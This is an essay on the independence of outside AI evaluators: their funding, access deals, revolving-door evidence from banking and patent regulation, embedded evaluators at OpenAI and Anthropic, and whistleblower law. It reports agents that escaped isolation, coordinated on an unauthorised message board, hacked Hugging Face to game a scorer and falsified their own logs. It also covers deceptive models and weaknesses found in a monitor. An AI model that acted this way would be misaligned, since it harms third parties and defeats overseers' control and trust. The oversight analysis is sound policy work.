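METR, which grew out of Christiano's research centre, is funded mainly by donations. In 2024 it received $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. It has accepted free access and computing credits from AI companies, but it does not take payment from them for evaluating their models. A developer therefore cannot pressure METR by threatening to stop paying, but it can still decide which models METR sees, when, and with how much supporting information.

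Evaluators' terms of access to models have varied widely. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to METR's staff, then still part of Christiano's centre, for testing. They could not fine-tune the model and did not test the version that OpenAI released. In April 2025, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and that its results probably understated what the model could do.

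METR got more information for GPT-5 that August. OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about training, including whether anything had taught the model to hide its reasoning. METR needed those answers because it was drawing conclusions from the reasoning, but it could not verify them independently. In return for the information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could at least take it into account, and said it applied to none of its other published reports.

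Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue aims of their own. It has received philanthropic grants and done commercial work. When Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it could read only summaries of the model's reasoning, and a summary may omit a model's plans to deceive someone.

In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and recommended that Anthropic not release it, even for use inside the company, because it deceived so readily. Anthropic published that advice and reported that it had changed the model before release. Early access let Apollo criticise a version that was still being trained.

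In early 2026, Apollo had access to Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release but declined to give a formal assessment, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments. Anthropic had the tools to suppress a model's awareness of tests, as it had done with Sonnet 4.5, but an evaluator with only a few days and no access to the activations could not do the same.

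Academics depend on universities, public grants and, to some extent, the companies, for example through OpenAI's Superalignment grants. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a safety research fund of more than $10 million, including philanthropic contributions. Researchers without a special agreement mostly use the same products as ordinary customers, and the terms of service can forbid the tests they want to run.

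In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter in support. The proposal would have been a small burden on companies because it did not require them to reveal anything. It also would not have given academics access to unreleased models. Its main benefit would have been to stop companies from choosing their critics by deciding whose accounts to close.

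Before the autumn of 2026, when some developers began letting evaluators work inside their companies, outside testing was mostly by invitation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, had started to change this. It commits its signatories to using independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Companies still have a lot of say over which evaluators they use.

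### Brundage's auditing institute

Miles Brundage tried to change the system of invitations by launching the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, fifteen months after leaving OpenAI. It had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would fund 14 people for two years. The donors included foundations, an AI insurance company and some current and former employees of frontier developers, but no executives. AVERI works on standards and policies that would make rigorous audits normal, but does not audit companies itself.

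In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with Dreksler and many others, the institute proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to take much of what the company tells them on trust. At higher levels, they get more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they monitor the company continuously and closely enough to catch it if it is actively trying to deceive them, which might be necessary if rival countries signed a treaty on AI. Brundage and his coauthors want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon.

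These levels help because "independently tested" can describe anything from a weekend of prompts to months of access. METR's evaluation of GPT-4 and a fourth-level audit would have almost nothing in common. But AVERI has not solved the shortage of auditors. Brundage knows what to ask OpenAI because he spent years there, and some of AVERI's money comes from people who own shares in the companies it wants audited. Like Burns, he can be both unusually well qualified and open to suspicion.

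### Do future jobs make regulators lenient?

Other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. Economists call movement between regulators and the companies they regulate the revolving door, and have proposed two opposite effects. An official who hopes for a job in industry might work hard to show valuable skills, or might be lenient with likely employers. Both effects can occur at once, so distinguishing them requires data on individual careers.

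The best-known evidence for the first effect concerns lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, follows the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measures how tough each case was by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal charges accompanied the case, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

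On average, SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the agency had been more aggressive than their colleagues. Those firms apparently wanted people who had proved they could win. The researchers found some signs of leniency, however, among lawyers based in Washington. The study cannot show that the hope of a job made anyone tougher, because the ablest lawyers may have been both more aggressive in court and more attractive to employers. It covers only cases the SEC brought, so it would miss a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by dropping an investigation.

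Tabakovic and Wollmann found the opposite in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), a study of US patent examiners. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join law firms that file patent applications for clients. The researchers matched examiners' decisions on a very large number of applications with the jobs the examiners later took. They could then compare how an examiner treated the firm that later hired them with how the same examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that firm.

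Examiners granted between 10% and 20% more patents to their future employers, depending on the comparison. For example, an examiner who normally approved 60 of every 100 applications would have approved 66 to 72 of every 100 from a future employer. The difference was largest when firms were hiring. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms where they might have wanted to work, and special knowledge of one firm's applications can't easily explain that. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that these patents were weaker.

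A third study, *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), helps explain why agencies lose people. It traced the careers of American bank regulators using a large collection of online CVs. More regulators left for the private sector when the economy was booming, and highly educated staff left sooner. Movement in both directions increased when enforcement was intense. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi saw this as evidence against the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for jobs, since strict enforcement makes a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks.

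### How much of this applies to AI

The SEC result applies to AI in that a researcher at AISI or METR can impress a future employer by being thorough. A developer has good reason to hire an evaluator who finds flaws its own staff missed. Irving's and Burns's careers also suggest that skills carry over between developers and evaluators.

But an SEC lawyer usually moves to a law firm, which was not the defendant in the lawyer's cases. An AI evaluator who moves to industry is likely to join a company whose models the evaluator has tested. In this respect, AI evaluation is more like patent examination, where the firm that hires an examiner has benefited directly from that examiner's decisions.

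The labour market makes this worse because alignment research has only a few employers. The three largest developers make most of the models that need testing, so almost every frontier model AISI evaluates comes from a company that might later hire someone on its staff. Examiners were lenient towards firms that might hire them even before any particular firm had made an offer, so a rule that evaluators must step aside once they start talking to a company about a job would come too late.

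On the other hand, leniency should be less common among AI evaluators than among patent examiners. Patent examiners make thousands of routine decisions largely on their own, and hardly anyone notices a single generous one. AI evaluators work in teams on a few prominent models, so colleagues can object to a weak conclusion. If they declare a model safe and it then attacks a hospital's computers, people will ask who tested it. No one has measured how lenient AI evaluators are, and it would be hard to do so with methods like those used to study patent examiners, because AISI has tested dozens of models while patent examiners have handled millions of applications.

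Publication affects which of the two incentives is stronger. A developer sees the results of tests on its own models even when the public does not, so an evaluator whose results stay secret can impress it with either skill or leniency. When results are public, other researchers can check them, and an evaluator who was too lenient risks damaging a reputation that every employer values. The US centre gave up one of the easiest protections against capture when it stopped publishing, just as it was losing its leaders.

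In the bank study, the most educated regulators left soonest when industry was booming, as AI is now. This suggests a simpler danger: an institute may never become lenient and still fail because its best people stay for only eighteen months. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and his co-authors recommend could make this worse, since a young researcher may refuse a government job that prevents a return to the labs for two years. Paying people during the cooling-off period would help, but it would be expensive for a centre with $10 million.

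None of these studies tests the objection to Burns, which was that he might still be loyal to a former employer. The patent study concerns the hope of future employment. The findings do suggest that excluding people who have worked in industry would not solve that problem, because Fall, or any academic who ran the centre, could also have taken a job at an AI company afterwards.

Changing how evaluators are paid and chosen may work better than screening their careers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested such changes with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also repeated some measurements and later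 paid auditors more for accuracy.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much each change contributed.

METR already refuses payment from developers, but a developer still decides whether to invite it. A central fund could pay for evaluations, and a government could choose the evaluator. Random assignment would be difficult with so few competent groups, and repeat tests would require a developer to give a second group the same access as the first. A second team could quickly expose a false test score, but a judgement about whether a model might one day escape control is harder to repeat than a pollution measurement, because two honest teams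 might interpret the same scores differently.

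## Evaluators inside the labs and the OpenAI dismissals, July to December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than in its customer products. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face's servers and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. A model that OpenAI used only for internal research drove most of the activity. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), customer data and the company's products were not affected.

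The incident led to an outside investigation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic then agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices for longer periods. In between, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom said the company had objected to how he communicated with an outside evaluator.

### What METR investigated

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility five days later. On 28 July METR proposed that AI companies keep a systematic record of cases where agents defy their developers' intentions and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, as The Decoder reported. The next evening two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, began work at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control.

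OpenAI asked Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to study how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. In their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved.

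Many of the agents were working on tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined contained at least one false entry, though all were small trials and easy to spot. Even small trials are worrying because developers rely on such transcripts to monitor their agents.

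The report reached no conclusion about OpenAI's safeguards. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded from the study the effectiveness of the safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agents had left their first message for one another on 12 May and were still breaking into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. OpenAI supplied those dates, and the outside researchers did not check them.

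According to OpenAI's own account, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July other staff opened a security incident because the agents had overloaded a shared system. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board, so they rebuilt the system and let the tests resume. An evaluator who arrived in late July with seven agreed questions could only help explain what had followed, but one who talked regularly with people throughout the company might have heard about the board in May.

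### How the invitation affected the investigation

OpenAI cooperated more than it had first promised. It had planned a two-day visit, but the researchers questioned how it had put together their data and pointed out gaps, so it invited them back twice and gave them more data. They received about 1,300 transcripts in all, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They didn't have time to read all of this, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

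OpenAI used its redaction rights to limit the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues said that, apart from the redactions they describe in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use.

They also admitted in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. This was an unusually honest admission. It shows how much influence a company like OpenAI has over researchers, without needing to threaten or pay them, because it can choose not to invite anyone next time.

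METR later tested part of OpenAI's safeguards. According to METR's list of its work, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. METR published this in October, three months after the incident, and the test covered only the monitoring. METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in the spring and had also found weaknesses that the company had missed. These results suggest that outsiders with inside access can usefully examine a developer's defences.

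The incident also strengthened the case for having evaluators present throughout development. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have prevented the break-in because it began much earlier. A model may do harm inside a company before its release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which can't be assessed by testing the model alone. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support it. The model that led the attack was not meant for release, so it would not have reached a final round of testing.

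### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

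OpenAI said more on 9 October, after the three researchers had sent a letter to its safety oversight groups and made it public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the company said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

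The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, the group the company had brought in after the break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

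In the letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside monitors.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information changed hands, whether it reached anyone who could misuse it, which rule each person broke, or whether all three did the same thing. Korbak and Balesni described quite different kinds of outside work, so a single explanation may not fit both. No independent party has published a review of the evidence.

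The available information does not show who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee whose job includes talking to evaluators can still tell them too much. Evaluators can also be targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its computer systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive. But OpenAI could have described the type of information involved and the rule at issue without revealing the secret. Because it has described neither, remaining staff must guess what they may safely tell an evaluator, and they will probably err on the side of saying too little because they could lose their jobs.

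The dismissals matter to outside evaluators as well as to the three people who lost their jobs. Evaluators can ask for logs and test results only if they know these exist, and they often learn this from employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The team that saw the message board in May had this kind of knowledge. If the dismissals discourage such people from talking, evaluators will learn less from any access OpenAI gives them, even if the company never formally restricts it.

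### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators and give them continuing access similar to an employee's. Altman then said that OpenAI would also offer "employee-like access", and both companies signed the White House accord later that month.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun hosting independent evaluators, starting with a team from METR. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026)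 emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The table compares the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication | Company's control |
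|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from models and the company's safety practices | Six people with employee-like access | METR publishes its results without a veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Two public reports | OpenAI can request redactions and delays, and approves most staff contacts |
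| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records | METR publishes independently | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a few models, their reasoning and selected tests | One report, on released models only | OpenAI approves the team and any extra access, and can request redactions and delays |
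| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Analysis of models' internals | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |

METR has the broadest access at Anthropic, where its staff can look for problems that nobody thought to put in a contract. At OpenAI, each group has a defined subject. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx complained that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work.

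OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her claim has some merit, because METR can choose its own priorities within the training run it is studying, which is OpenAI's largest. An evaluator who had only the finished model could not examine how misbehaviour developed during such a run.

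In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilot did not fulfil Altman's September promise. That seems right. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is a weak external check because OpenAI could still buy it.

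### Who decides what the public sees

An evaluator's right to publish is less useful when the company can redact the evidence. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster.

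METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, say which conclusions depended on that material, and list important evidence that it could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers could not check whether METR had interpreted it correctly. They had to trust METR's judgement, so its independence matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

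The report still prompted calls for regulation and new worries about how close companies were to AI that improves itself. To its credit, Anthropic had let an outsider publish an uncomfortable conclusion about the company.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo are partly similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its case. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. They let readers tell whether an evaluator found nothing or could not look.

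Information from employees is more tightly controlled. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule protects the company from rumours and the public from mistakes. But if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager might not want the company to know about the conversation, particularly after the October dismissals. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list.

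Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but an additional restriction bars it from publishing any results about that model. If that rule had covered the August investigation, the researchers could not have reported on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This lets it bypass managers, which is useful because safety staff now report to the research division, but the committee can help only if it is willing to overrule those managers.

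OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A short delay gives a company time to fix a security flaw before criminals read about it. But if the finding concerns a model about to be released, a delay of even a few weeks could make the report useless to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

Neither company is legally required to keep its evaluators. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. METR's access at Anthropic is ongoing, but Anthropic can withdraw it. An evaluator in this position has to consider, as METR did in August, whether it will lose access if it writes a critical report.

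### How METR compares with a resident bank examiner

Anthropic likened METR's team to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is reasonable about where the evaluators sit and how much they can see, but much less accurate about their powers.

METR cannot compel anyone at Anthropic to answer a question or change a training run. By contrast, federal law allows bank examiners to look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find dangerous practices, their agency can order the bank to end them.

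METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish. Bank examination reports are confidential, and the public usually learns what examiners thought only after a bank has failed or paid a fine. METR lacks the legal authority that lets examiners do without publicity, so most of its power comes from publishing, and each redaction reduces that power.

They are also funded differently. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charges the banks compulsory fees, so a bank can't cut off the money after a harsh report. METR relies on donations, and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, far more than it had when it began. It probably has enough money to withstand losing any one company's goodwill, but it would still need the access that comes with that goodwill.

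Banks could once influence their supervision by choosing their regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation as accommodating. Congress voted to abolish the agency in 2010. AI developers can still choose among several evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

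Its largest partner is the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Accounting had a similar problem, and after the Enron scandal Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. That standard would be hard to apply strictly to a firm with Accenture's interests. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for this work.

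### When inspectors grow close to the people they inspect

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab employees. Gyges argues that professional rules would disqualify an accountant with similar ties. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. In September, before Anthropic had published its terms, he wrote that the plan looked like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's November assessment makes that accusation hard to sustain, but his point about authority still holds.

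Regulators rotate inspectors to limit personal loyalty. The OCC normally replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, generally limits them to seven years at one site. Federal law also makes many senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they recently supervised. OpenAI's protocols for its four evaluators include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotation is harder in AI because few people can do the work, and most of those who could replace an evaluator have friends at the same companies. They may also hope for a job there, which can make an inspector lenient, as the study of patent examiners found.

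Legal powers and rotation have not been enough to prevent the capture of bank examiners. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failures. In 2009 he reported that its supervisors were too deferential to banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. One person told him that newly arrived examiners showed signs of capture within weeks.

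Beim's report drew wide attention in 2014, when ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published recordings by Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed had fired her in 2012 after about seven months. Segarra said it did so because she refused to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. As in the OpenAI case, outsiders had two accounts of a dismissal and little way to tell which was right. But the regulator, not the bank, fired Segarra, so employing evaluators outside the company does not by itself protect them.

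In 2017 the OCC reviewed its supervision of Wells Fargo and found a different failure. The bank's employees had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. By early 2010 the agency's examiners knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about abuse of the sales incentives, but the review found no evidence that they had pressed the bank to investigate the cause. The examiners had access and warnings from staff, but did not act for years.

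Overseers who work at a distance from a company can also be influenced by its interests. In 2002 workers discovered that corrosion had eaten almost through the steel lid of a reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Headquarters staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had earlier allowed the plant to postpone an inspection that would have required a shutdown. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to reduce the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced that decision.

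Embedded evaluators also need someone to check them. Different groups could examine the same training run, or a team that has never worked at the company could occasionally review METR's unredacted evidence. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. With a repeatable test, a second group can find out whether the first was too generous.

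### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California law has given some additional protection to employees who want to warn outsiders. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

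These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

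SB 53 does not list independent evaluators or journalists among those to whom staff can report. An OpenAI researcher who reported a serious danger to the attorney general would have a strong claim to protection, but a much weaker one if they told METR instead, even if METR was working in OpenAI's offices at its invitation. From what is public, the law does not appear to cover Korbak's conversations with METR, though other employment laws might apply. The 2024 right-to-warn letter asked companies to provide a channel for reporting to a suitable independent organisation, and the law still leaves that decision to them.

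SB 53's threshold is another difficulty, because in May nobody at OpenAI could easily have shown that agents leaving notes for each other posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. Embedded evaluators most need to hear about early, ambiguous signs like this one. The law is also of little use to the evaluators themselves, because it protects a developer's employees and METR's staff are not employed by Anthropic or OpenAI. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers who report concerns to the government or to their employers.

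A fairly small change would close much of this gap. Lawmakers could allow safety staff to speak confidentially to any evaluator that a developer has admitted, and bar the evaluator from passing on trade secrets. The developer could still protect its secrets from competitors, but it could no longer treat the conversation itself as misconduct. OpenAI and Anthropic could write these terms into their evaluators' contracts without waiting for a law.

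### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, is the most direct proposal to place government evaluators inside AI companies. As Transformer described it in December 2026, the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up government evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None of the three has become law. Amodei's November outline for legislation also called for evaluators inside the labs and government power to stop risky training.

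METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident in September, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to Congress about misaligned AI. The two evaluators could inform lawmakers about events inside the companies partly because OpenAI and others had given them access.

A government evaluator could correct the main weakness of the current arrangements, which is that a company can end the visit or decide which questions are in scope. Evaluators would also need a legal right to speak privately with any employee. Otherwise a developer could comply with the law and still let them speak only to people it had approved.

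The government would find it much harder to supply the evaluators. All three proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre that lost two directors in four months and stopped publishing its research. Compulsory fees, like those banks pay, could fund better salaries and protect the budget from a hostile administration. A legal duty to publish conclusions would make it harder for officials to suppress them. Without such protections, a government team could tell the public less than METR does, even if it had more power.

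Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At OpenAI, only two months passed between the agents' first note and the Hugging Face break-in. Congress could shorten the wait by first giving legal force to existing agreements, for example by requiring a developer to explain publicly why it had removed an evaluator. It could then add government staff as hiring allowed.
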